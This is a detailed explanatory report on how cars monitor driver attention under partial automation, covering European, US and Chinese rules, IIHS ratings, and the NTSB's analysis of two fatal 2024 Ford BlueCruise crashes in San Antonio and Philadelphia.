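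Alcohol impairment is harder to detect because a drunk driver may keep looking at the road, and drooping eyelids can also come from tiredness. Euro NCAP offers 2 of its 25 driver-monitoring points for detecting impairment other than fatigue, but sets no blood-alcohol level at which a system must respond. The manufacturer describes its method in a dossier, and Euro NCAP can check it. In the United States, NHTSA has missed a legal deadline for requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger cars, according to the NTSB.

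### Eyes on the road and mind elsewhere

A driver daydreaming with her eyes forward passes both timer rules. Nearly all the Volvo test drivers would also have passed, including those who hit the obstacle, because a camera could not have detected that they were waiting for the car to act.

Software might infer that a driver's mind is wandering from their eye movements, because someone deep in thought tends to stare ahead and check the mirrors and instruments less. A system could treat a long stare as a warning sign, but this would probably cause false alarms, since an alert driver on an empty highway may also look straight ahead for a while. Ford's rule instead counted an unbroken stare through the windshield as full attention.

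*European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness* listed cognitive distraction (distraction of the mind rather than the eyes) among the risks that future protocols might cover. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol has no test for it. The protocol requires the camera system to keep working while the driver talks but does not treat conversation as a distraction.

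### How accurate the systems are

Two numbers describe a monitoring system's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of distracted moments that the system detects, and the false alert rate is how often it warns an attentive driver. Manufacturers report both to Euro NCAP using the form in its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025).

A system with a high true positive rate can still annoy drivers. If a system catches 95 percent of long glances away and gives one false alert per hour, a careful driver who takes one long glance every five hours would hear about five false alerts for each correct one. She might reasonably start to ignore the alerts. For a driver who looks at her phone every few minutes, almost every alert would be correct.

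Euro NCAP's laboratories check the manufacturers' claims on a test track. The test driver watches the road for at least four seconds, then looks at a chosen spot until the warning comes, while a video camera records the timing. The laboratory randomly selects at least half of the places where the manufacturer says the system can detect a gaze, excluding driving-related ones such as mirrors. A warning for a long glance may deviate from the declared time by 0.2 seconds, and a warning for accumulated short glances by 2 seconds. In the typing example, a car could therefore warn later than 11.3 seconds and still pass. The testers also drive on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, and the car can lose its points over serious complaints.

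These checks can show that a system does not do what its maker claims, but they do not measure how often it misses distracted drivers in ordinary use. The test driver sits naturally and looks steadily at a known spot, which ordinary distracted drivers may not do.

The NTSB examined Ford's system in November 2024 with Ford's help. Investigators sat a man in a parked 2022 Mach-E and placed four markers on either side of the windshield zone's lower edge, about 3 inches from it, which was just beyond the system's maximum error. They then recorded which zone the software chose as he looked at each marker. Without a phone in the way, the software chose the correct zone for all four markers and for a fifth on top of the steering wheel. These five readings show that the zones worked roughly as Ford described, but a test of one person in a parked car cannot establish an accuracy rate for drivers of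 different heights in moving, vibrating cars.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU has required an advanced driver distraction warning system in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, according to the NTSB's account of the rules. The system must monitor the driver's gaze and warn when it detects distraction, whether the driver is steering by hand or using partial automation. Separate EU technical rules cover drowsiness warnings.

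Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary and separate from legal requirements, so a carmaker can sell a car that scores badly. To get a top rating, the car needs a camera-based system that tracks the driver's eyes. A system earns driver-monitoring points only if it switches itself on at the start of every trip and the driver cannot adjust its sensitivity or turn it off with a single quick press.

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together, and asked NHTSA to then require Level 2 cars to meet it. In 2022, NHTSA included driver monitoring in a five- and ten-year plan for its car-rating program. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest but that the agency had enough expertise to write a standard on its own. That November, NHTSA presented the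 first results of some of its research at a public meeting.

NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for designing built-in screens and other devices recommend that no glance away from the road last more than 2 seconds. This is the closest thing to a US figure for how long a driver can look away, but the guidelines are advice on device design and do not require cars to detect longer glances.

In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) closed its two older requests to NHTSA as superseded and asked it more directly to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. At a minimum, the systems should warn about short glances away from the road that add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time their warnings to minimize how long the driver looks away. The NTSB asked for a reply within 90 days. Its request sets no time limits for glances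 or resets, so NHTSA would still have to choose them, and rules like Ford's and Euro NCAP's differ on those limits.

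## How cars warn, restrict or replace an inattentive driver

When a driver monitoring system classifies the driver as inattentive, most cars first show a message on the dashboard, then add sound and vibration if the driver does not respond, and eventually slow down on their own. Some designs try to reduce the need for these steps by giving the driver more to do or by limiting where and how the driver-assistance system works.

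### From the first warning to the last resort

On the 2022 Mach-E, the first warning depends on where the driver is looking. The NTSB describes this sequence:

1. After 5 seconds without a look at the road, a message appears on the instrument panel. If the driver is looking anywhere else in the car, a chime sounds as well.
2. If the first warning was only a message, the chime follows 3 seconds later.
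3. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a vibration.
4. If that fails too, the car brakes. It slows to 10 km/h (6 mph) if the lane lines are visible and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops completely if the lines are not visible.

Ford leaves out the chime at first for drivers looking at the instrument panel because they will probably notice a message there, while a driver reading a phone will probably miss it. UNECE follows the same reasoning in UN Regulation No 171, its rule for Level 2 systems, which requires a request to look at the road to combine a visual signal with sound or vibration unless the car can ensure that the driver has seen the visual signal.

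UNECE also sets a time limit for each step. The table gives those limits for speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. For looking away, it also shows how far a car travels at 75 mph by each limit.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Distance at 75 mph | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 168 m | 5 seconds (10 if the eyes are on the road) |
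| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 268 m | 15 seconds (20) |
| Alert to take direct control | 13 seconds | 436 m | No separate limit |
| Car begins to stop by itself | 18 seconds | 603 m | 25 seconds (30) |

These limits are too long to prevent most crashes into stopped vehicles. At 75 mph, a driver whose first warning comes after 5 seconds travels nearly 300 m between looking away and stopping, so warnings have to prevent crashes mainly by making long glances less common. The last steps are more useful when a driver has fallen asleep or become ill, because a car that continued at 75 mph would travel about 2 km in the next minute.

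The IIHS studied a 2020 Model 3 with an older version of Tesla's Autopilot, which checked the driver's attention only through a steering-torque sensor. If the sensor detected no hands on the wheel for a short time, the center screen showed a gray icon, a flashing blue light and a written message. The driver could clear them by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or turning a dial on the wheel. Otherwise, the visual and audible alarms grew stronger until Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

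Tesla now also uses a cabin camera, and since its 2023 recall it can suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings. In Europe, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a "hands-off, eyes-on" system, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

GM's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped highways, first warns the driver by flashing a light bar on the steering wheel, green and then red. It then beeps or vibrates the seat and gives a spoken instruction. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop and contacts GM's emergency service.

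Lockouts differ in how much inattention triggers them. At a minimum, UNECE requires carmakers to disable the system until the next engine start if the car has begun stopping by itself more than once. Under this minimum, a driver can ignore one entire escalation of warnings and switch the system back on. The Autopilot version that IIHS studied locked the driver out after one such escalation. A drawback of strict lockouts is that a driver who fell asleep then has to drive on, tired, without steering assistance.

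### Whether warnings bring attention back

Drivers usually respond to warnings quickly. The 14 volunteers in IIHS's month-long Tesla study drove a little more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. On average, they responded to the initial reminder within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings, fewer than 2 percent, escalated.

Drivers also got better at keeping reminders from escalating. Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent and escalations fell by 64 percent, so a reminder became about 70 percent less likely to escalate. Reminders became about half a second shorter after the first week.

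The study's video showed that the drivers' attention around the reminders got worse over the month, even though they seem to have become more responsive on those numbers alone. The longer they used Autopilot, the sooner they let go of the wheel again once a reminder ended. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel, and some used this to carry on with what they were doing.

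Reminders therefore seem to have affected attention only briefly, and the effect got shorter with practice. Its exact length is uncertain because the video analysis stopped ten seconds after each reminder, so it could not show whether a driver who had just nudged the wheel watched the road for the following minute. The sample was also small, and the system asked drivers to move the wheel, which they could do without looking up.

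A camera-based warning might work better than one the driver can stop by nudging the steering wheel, since the driver has to look toward the road to stop it. But if the system accepts a quick glance, as Ford's did, drivers can learn to give one as easily as a nudge. UNECE sets the same minimum as Ford's, 0.2 seconds, for a look to count as renewed attention, but it also requires the look to be long enough for the situation and the carmaker to have a strategy for repeated short glances.

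Of the 72 escalations, 16 ended in a lockout, which disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, and three others accounted for the remaining four. Lockouts evidently did not teach the driver with 12 to respond in time. Most of the volunteers were never locked out, so the study cannot show whether the threat of a lockout influenced them.

The Volvo trial is another reason not to judge a reminder by its design. Volvo's second software update changed the car's attention reminders, but the group that drove with that update spent more time on other tasks than any other group. The groups also differed in ways other than the software. Crashes in Volvo's track test showed that a driver may not act even when a warning directs their eyes to the road.

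### Giving the driver something to do

Carmakers can instead design the steering to give drivers a reason to keep hold of the wheel. In ordinary lane centering, a motor keeps the car near the middle of the lane and resists a driver who turns the wheel. If the driver exceeds a set force, the motor stops resisting, and on some cars lane centering switches off.

Engineers can lower that force so that the driver and the motor steer together. The car then moves around a little within the lane, and feeling this movement discourages drivers from relying on the system too much. In research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), which the NTSB cites, shared steering improved drivers' engagement. It helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel, because a driver who is not holding the wheel cannot feel the movement or correct it.

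Shared steering can also reduce confusion about whether the system is on. BlueCruise stays active when the driver makes small corrections within the lane, whereas a firm turn of the wheel cancelled Autopilot's steering and could leave its cruise control running. UNECE rules allow small corrections, for example around a pothole, and cap the force needed to override the steering at 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg.

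A carmaker can also involve the driver in decisions. Under UNECE's rules for driver-confirmed maneuvers, the car proposes a lane change on its display and may proceed only if the driver confirms and no inattention warning is active. After confirmation, the target lane must be clear and the reason for the maneuver must still exist. Having to confirm gives the driver a reason to check the mirrors, but a driver can tap the stalk without checking them.

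Under UNECE's original text, a car that initiates a maneuver itself should tell the driver at least 3 seconds ahead "where possible". The average takeover time in Zhang's collection of experiments was 2.72 seconds, so many drivers would need most of that notice, or more, just to take control.

Limits on use do not depend on the driver's attention. Ford uses the car's map to restrict hands-free driving to approved highways, a method called geofencing. After a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six other carmakers for safeguards that keep their systems from working in conditions they were not designed for. In its review of Ford's BlueCruise, the agency praised the geofencing but noted that the hands-on mode still worked on most marked roads.

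Under UNECE rules, a Level 2 system may not assist above the country's highest speed limit, and drivers may not set a standard margin for exceeding posted limits. In the United States, by contrast, Ford's Intelligent cruise control let drivers choose a margin of up to 20 mph. UNECE also requires a fastened seat belt and working emergency braking before the system can start.

Driver-assistance systems could also adapt their limits to the road. The NTSB pointed out that BlueCruise neither reduced the allowed speed margin nor warned drivers sooner in a work zone, though it could have done both without a better camera or a more attentive driver.

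### Hands on the wheel or hands free

Few studies directly compare hands-on and hands-free systems. The experiments on silent failures suggest that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel protects against the car steering out of its lane but may do little to prevent a crash with a stopped vehicle ahead.

Holding a phone slows a driver who has to take over from the system. A hands-on rule could also make it harder to hold one, but a driver can still keep one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other.

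How a car enforces its attention rule probably matters more than the rule itself. The older Autopilot checked only that drivers had their hands on the wheel, so they could satisfy it while reading. The Mach-E's hands-on mode also checked the driver's eyes. The evidence favors monitoring the eyes for missed obstacles and the hands for steering errors. Monitoring both has the strongest case, because it covers both kinds of failure.

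The effect of hands-free driving on drivers' beliefs is less clear. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across three manufacturers. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more activities unrelated to driving. The systems differed in many ways, so the survey cannot show that hands-free driving caused the difference in comfort.

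### Nuisance, avoidance and privacy

About half of the 3,858 reminders in the Tesla study, or roughly one every six miles, came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. These reminders were false alarms about whether the driver was holding the wheel, though a hand on the wheel does not show that the driver was watching the road. Drivers who get this many have good reason to learn the quickest way to silence them.

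Frequent warnings may lead some drivers to stop using the system and others to keep using it but defeat the check, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel. Stopping is a loss only if partial automation makes driving safer. Defeating the check puts the driver in more danger. Carmakers that want people to use their systems have an incentive to warn less.

Monitoring also creates a record of the driver. Ford's camera module stores gaze data from the five seconds before a crash and a single picture of the driver from two seconds before it. A separate program records data every second while the car is on an approved highway, including the car's location and any warnings about the driver's eyes or hands, and periodically sends the data to Ford. Drivers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but can later opt out and keep using the system. According to the NTSB, Ford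 combines the data and removes identifying details before using it to evaluate the system.

Investigators' need for crash data conflicts with drivers' privacy. The NTSB wants cars to record more about partial automation, including driver alerts, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. A car could keep such data on board and overwrite it unless a crash occurs, which would expose less about ordinary trips. UNECE requires carmakers to explain how drivers can manage their privacy but leaves the details to other laws.

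### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS began rating attention safeguards in March 2024 to press carmakers to improve them. For a good rating, a system must:

- monitor both the driver's gaze and the position of the hands;
- use several types of alert that escalate quickly;
- respond to an unresponsive driver by slowing the car, notifying the manufacturer and staying off for the rest of the drive;
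- involve the driver in automatic lane changes;
- let the driver steer without switching lane centering off;
- never resume by itself after a long stop, or when the driver is not looking at the road;
- work only with the seat belt fastened and with emergency braking and lane-departure prevention switched on.

Of the first 14 systems IIHS rated for safeguards, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists Lexus's Teammate as acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and a Nissan system as marginal, and Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving among the poor ones.

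The overall rating does not show the large differences in how the systems handle an unresponsive driver. Only Super Cruise took all three steps that IIHS wants in that situation. The BMW, Lexus, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla systems took two, the Ford, Nissan and Volvo systems took one, and the Genesis systems took none. A car can therefore handle a sleeping driver well and still score poorly because it does little to keep an awake driver involved.

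These ratings describe the software the cars had at the time, which carmakers can update. They also measure features rather than crashes. In its 2026 report, the NTSB wrote that both IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other systems, which is hard to reconcile with IIHS's own poor overall rating. The NTSB also noted that the two organizations disagreed about some vehicles, and took this as a sign that the field needs an agreed standard.

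### UN Regulation No 171 and Tesla's approval

UN Regulation No 171, which took effect in September 2024, is a legal requirement for approval, unlike the IIHS ratings. It originally required cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and to ask the driver to hold the wheel after no more than ten seconds of hands-free driving. UNECE has been loosening the hands-free limit and tightening the monitoring requirements to compensate.

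The latest major revision, the 02 series of amendments, passed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026). The proposal, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covered maneuvers that the car starts by itself away from highways, including while it is not asking the driver to hold the wheel. It also called for stronger monitoring and warnings, physical tests, and checks on cars already in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway objected earlier in the talks because it was concerned that hands-off driving and system-initiated maneuvers could bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

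Norway's objection is persuasive because the driver's legal role stays the same even as the car takes over more of the driving. When the car steers, chooses lanes and makes turns, the driver has little left to do except notice its mistakes. Better monitoring can show that the driver is looking ahead, but UNECE acknowledges that current systems cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is wandering.

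The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, went beyond the common European rules when it approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on April 10, 2026. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes this as an approval under Regulation No 171. *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (UNN, 2026) reports that RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, an exemption for new technology that does not comply with existing rules. Both accounts can be true if the regulation covers some of the system's functions and the exemption covers the rest.

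RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to Popa, so outsiders cannot check the evidence that persuaded it. By November 19, 11 other EU countries had recognized the approval, most recently Italy. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) puts the 12 countries' share of the EU's population at 28.6 percent.

Approval for the whole EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the population. Even if Germany and France joined all 12 in voting for it, the total would be 14 states and 62.4 percent. A committee of member states has discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and is due to discuss it again on December 15, 2026, when it may vote. A rejection would cancel the national approvals, according to Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*.

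Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because regulators were concerned that the old name could mislead drivers, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Delays Vote On Tesla's Assisted Driving System To December 15* (2026). UNECE discourages misleading names and requires warnings because both affect how closely drivers supervise the car.

### China's rules for combined driver assistance

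In April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems could do. In September 2025, it published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2, and planned to apply it from 2027. The draft would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze and to warn a disengaged driver. Like UNECE's rule, it would set conditions for selling a car. The United States sets no such conditions for Level 2 systems.

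### Stopping in a live lane

When a driver stops responding, the car can keep driving unsupervised or stop in its lane, and both are dangerous. Stationary vehicles are what other cars' software handles worst. A driver approaching at 75 mph on an ordinary cruise control that ignores stopped vehicles would have to notice the stopped car without help.

The risk grows with every minute the car stays stopped in the lane. At 300 vehicles an hour, one arrives every 12 seconds on average, so a car that stays for five minutes depends on about 25 drivers noticing it in time. Traffic slowing behind the car would protect it somewhat, but late at night the next driver may have no queue ahead as a warning.

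Ford's option of slowing to 10 km/h reduces the danger only slightly compared with stopping. A car coming from behind at 75 mph would still approach at a relative speed of about 69 mph, and the collision would have about 16 percent less energy than one with a stopped car. The approaching car's radar might more easily distinguish a slow car from a sign or bridge, but its driver would have little more time to react.

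Pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane, if the car can do it. UNECE requires cars that offer driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes to be able to move toward a slower or emergency lane on a highway when stopping for an unresponsive driver, where this is possible and safe. Cars without such a feature may stop in their lane. Changing lanes with nobody watching is also risky because the car must find a gap and recognize a usable shoulder, which some highways lack.

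Two fatal US crashes in October 2025 involved Teslas stopped in traffic lanes. On the evening of October 6, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. Shortly after 3 a.m. on October 31, a pickup struck another 2020 Model 3 from behind on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, killing its driver. Popa, drawing on Electrek's reporting, writes that Tesla's filings to NHTSA listed driver assistance as verified engaged and the car's speed as zero in both crashes.

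In both reports, Tesla redacted the crash narrative, the software version and the operating-area field as confidential business information. The cars may have stopped because their drivers did not respond to warnings, because the software braked for something that was not there, or because the drivers braked themselves. The "engaged" entry does not rule out any of these causes, because NHTSA's reporting order covers systems that were on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash.

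The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the cars stopped at the end of an escalation, Tesla would need to make them stop somewhere safer or summon help faster. If the software braked without cause, Tesla would need to fix the braking, and changing the escalation would not have prevented the crashes.

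## Two fatal crashes with Ford BlueCruise

Two crashes eight days apart in early 2024 killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running hands-free BlueCruise hit a car that had stopped in a highway lane. Both Fords were 2022 models with the same factory software, both crashes happened at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The cars kept a partial record of where each driver was looking, so investigators could compare each driver's behavior with what the attention safeguard registered. The safeguard failed in a different way in each crash.

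### San Antonio

On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, on his way home to Houston. BlueCruise was on and the car was traveling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the center lane. The Ford hit the Honda from behind, the Honda rolled onto its roof, and its driver died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries.

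The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol level was probably above 0.3 grams per deciliter, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, so he may have lost consciousness.

The Ford's driver had a good chance of noticing the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, by her own estimates, so the NTSB ruled out the possibility that her car had hidden the Honda from him until the last moment.

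The Ford's driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station. He said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the center screen.

### The glance record

A Ford data program logged the times of the car's alerts, and the camera module stored where the driver looked in the last 5 seconds before the crash. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact. Each alert came with a chime, which meant he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds. The table shows what followed, and its distances assume the car held its final speed.

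| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda at the start | Where he was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 5 | 875 feet | No detailed record (alert at 8 seconds) |
| 5 to 3.6 | 550 feet | Center screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 395 feet | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 350 feet | Center screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 175 feet | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 130 feet | Center screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 20 feet | Road |

According to the analysis in the NTSB report, he looked at the road for a total of 1 second in those five seconds. Another passage of the report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single look. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

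At 75 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 425 feet to stop, so the Ford's driver had to start reacting 3.9 seconds before impact. He was looking at the screen then, and he next looked at the road 0.3 seconds later, too late to stop. If he had recognized the Honda at that point and braked hard 1.5 seconds later, he would have hit it at about 26 mph instead of 75.

A look of 0.4 seconds can be enough to notice a hazard, but mainly when the driver expects one. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), in which people detected hazards in road scenes shown for less than half a second when half of the scenes contained one. In a study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the agency also cites, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time when only 1 percent of scenes contained one. A stopped car on a quiet highway at night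 is closer to the 1 percent condition.

### The record under the two timer rules

The driver's longest recorded look at the screen was 1.6 seconds. Under Ford's rule, every look at the road reset his timer, so it never came close to the 5-second limit in the recorded period.

Ford's system alerted the driver 8 seconds before impact, after he had looked away from the road for either 5 seconds (if he was looking elsewhere in the car) or 8 seconds (if at the instrument panel). Euro NCAP's 3-second limit on single long glances would have triggered a warning 10 or 13 seconds before impact, respectively.

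Whether Euro NCAP's limit on accumulated short glances would have triggered a warning depends on the seconds that nobody recorded. With that limit at 10 seconds in 30 and a 2-second reset, the possibilities are:

- If he watched the road for 2 seconds after the alert at 8 seconds, the total would have started again from zero. It would have reached about 4 seconds by the time of the crash, with no warning.
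- If he did not, but had done so between the two alerts, the known looks away add up to 9 seconds at impact when the alerted look lasted 5 seconds. That again gives no warning. When it lasted 8 seconds, the warning would have come 2.6 seconds before impact.
- If he never watched the road for 2 seconds between the two alerts, the total would have reached 10 seconds by the time of Ford's second alert, or earlier.

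Any more time spent looking away during the unrecorded seconds would have made the warning come earlier. Even so, the rule that seems best suited to this driver's behavior might not have triggered a warning. The NTSB wrote only that the Ford system's disregard of repeated short glances "may have been a factor".

### How long he looked away

The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. It added the 4 seconds from the camera record to two looks away that triggered alerts, each lasting 5 to 8 seconds.

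The first of those looks falls mostly outside the last 30 seconds. The alert 29 seconds before the crash came after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds, so he must have started looking away at least 34 seconds before the crash. Counting only the time that certainly falls within the last 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds. The NTSB's 14 to 20 seconds better fits a period of about 34 to 37 seconds. The lower end of either range is more likely if he was looking at the center screen, where the chime comes after 5 seconds rather than 8.

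All of these figures could be too low because they leave out any looking away that was too short to trigger an alert or that continued after one. The data program sent its last sample 6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB does not say what that sample contained.

Other gaps are larger. The BlueCruise module, which should have stored forward camera images and what the sensors detected, recorded nothing, so nobody can tell whether or when the car detected the Honda. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police video showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB writes that the collision warning began to engage only in the Philadelphia crash. But only the BlueCruise module records that warning, so almost the only evidence that it didn't engage in San Antonio is the driver's memory of hearing no alert. The agency also never obtained the records for his second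 phone.

### Whether another alert would have helped

The alert 8 seconds before impact came early enough for the driver to stop, since the Honda was about 875 feet away, twice the distance the car needed. If he had looked up and kept looking, he would have had about four seconds to recognize that the Honda was not moving, but by 5 seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again.

Euro NCAP's accumulated limit might have triggered a warning as late as 2.6 seconds before impact, which would have been too late for the driver to stop the car. If he had reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard, he would still have hit the Honda at about 55 mph. Steering into another lane might have worked, since traffic was light, but he would first have had to take in the scene.

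An earlier third alert would probably have had the same effect as the first two. The driver evidently looked up, since the alerts did not escalate, and then went back to the screen. The volunteers in IIHS's Tesla study also responded quickly to reminders and then returned to what they were doing. The system's weakness was how little attention it required after an alert, rather than a failure to alert him.

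Changing what the car does after a driver looks away seems more promising than adding more alerts. If the chime had continued until he had watched the road for 2 full seconds, and he had looked up promptly, he would have been looking ahead while the Honda was still more than 500 feet away. The car could also have ended hands-free driving or slowed down after two long looks away within half a minute. No test shows how drivers would react to either design, and some would find them annoying enough to stop using the system.

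The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted by the navigation screen and relied too much on the automation. His two long looks are better evidence of overreliance than distraction alone, because people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand. Few drivers steering by hand at 75 mph would look away for 5 seconds, because the car would drift. The driver had also bought the Ford new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so he had probably learned what BlueCruise would do while he was not looking.

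### Philadelphia

On March 3, 2024, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph. She was in the left lane of a work zone, where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

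The Ford's driver had been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter of blood serum. Serum gives a higher reading than whole blood, so the NTSB divided the figure by 1.2 to get 0.105. It then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour. The resulting estimate for the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Another blood sample contained THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but little can be concluded about her condition without knowing when the sample was collected.

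Hands-free BlueCruise had been on for about a minute and a half. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, it alerted the driver for looking away from the road, and 3 seconds later it recorded her eyes as back on the road. The data program transmits when the monitoring status changes, and it sent nothing more, which suggests that the car classified her as watching the road for the last 23 seconds. The camera module classified her that way with high confidence for the final 5 seconds.

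The single stored picture from 2 seconds before impact also shows her sitting upright, facing forward with her eyes open. But her left hand is holding a dark object with a straight lower edge near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it. The NTSB believes it was a phone. Phone records show no call or text message at the time of the crash, but investigators could not get the phone, so they don't know whether she was using an app.

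The car's sensors also failed to detect the stopped cars in time. In the last 2 seconds they first tracked a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. They then detected no vehicle ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when they registered a stationary one 49 feet away. The software gave that detection a confidence of 0, and automatic braking needed 5. The camera software identified no threat, although a camera image from 1 second before impact shows the Elantra in the lane and what looks like a person beside it. No sensor was blocked, and the record shows no faults.

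### The phone on the wheel

Investigators tested whether the monitoring system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. They used the parked Mach-E from the gaze-zone test and proceeded as follows:

1. They adjusted the steering column until the driver-facing camera had the same field of view as in the crash.
2. They seated a man so that his face, shoulders, forearms and fingers appeared where the driver's had.
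3. They had him hold a phone measuring 6 by 3 inches so that only its lower edge showed in the picture, as the object did in the crash picture.
4. They asked him to look at the phone and at the markers around the lower edge of the windshield, and noted the zone the software chose each time.

He repeated the looks with the phone upright, with it sideways and without it. "Windshield" in the table means the software counted him as watching the road.

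| Where he looked | No phone | Phone sideways | Phone upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Two markers on the lower windshield | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Marker below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Marker below the windshield, left | Instruments | Switched between the two | Instruments |

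The phone was in the driver's line of sight to the road. The camera on the steering column, which points at the driver's face, could not correct the mistake because a phone above the wheel is largely outside its view. The software correctly classified a glance at the bare top of the wheel, which is lower than the phone.

A stricter timer would not have helped, because the system was not counting these looks as time away from the road. The two crashes therefore need separate fixes, one to the rule that resets the timer and one to how the software classifies a look. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP's tests include phones held in the upper part of the steering wheel, where this driver's hands were. A camera mounted higher in the cabin could capture the phone. Software could also check for a phone's edge or a gripping hand, both visible in the image the Ford stored.

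The man was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, so the match was not exact. The test shows that a driver could read a phone in that position without getting an alert, but not that she was doing so. It also doesn't show that an alert would have saved the two men, since a driver with her blood alcohol level might have reacted slowly even with the phone put away.

Ford's monitoring systems detected three long looks away in the two crashes and alerted the drivers each time, but they missed repeated short looks in one car and probably a phone in the other. The NTSB's news release on its findings (NTSB, 2026) described the systems as ineffective at detecting distraction, which is broader than this evidence supports.

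### What 27 mph changed

The Elantra was visible from at least 524 feet (160 m) away if no other vehicle blocked the view. The table compares the work zone's speed limit with the Ford's approximate speed, assuming the same hard braking (7 m/s² on a dry road) as in the earlier calculations.

| | 45 mph | 72 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in a 1.5-second reaction | 30 m | 48 m |
| Braking distance | 29 m | 74 m |
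| Stopping distance | 59 m | 122 m |
| Stopping distance with a 2.5-second reaction | 79 m | 155 m |
| Time from first view to the Elantra | 7.9 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time available before braking must begin | 6.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

With a clear view, even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react could have stopped from 72 mph, but with only about 5 m to spare. From 45 mph, the same driver would have stopped with half the distance left.

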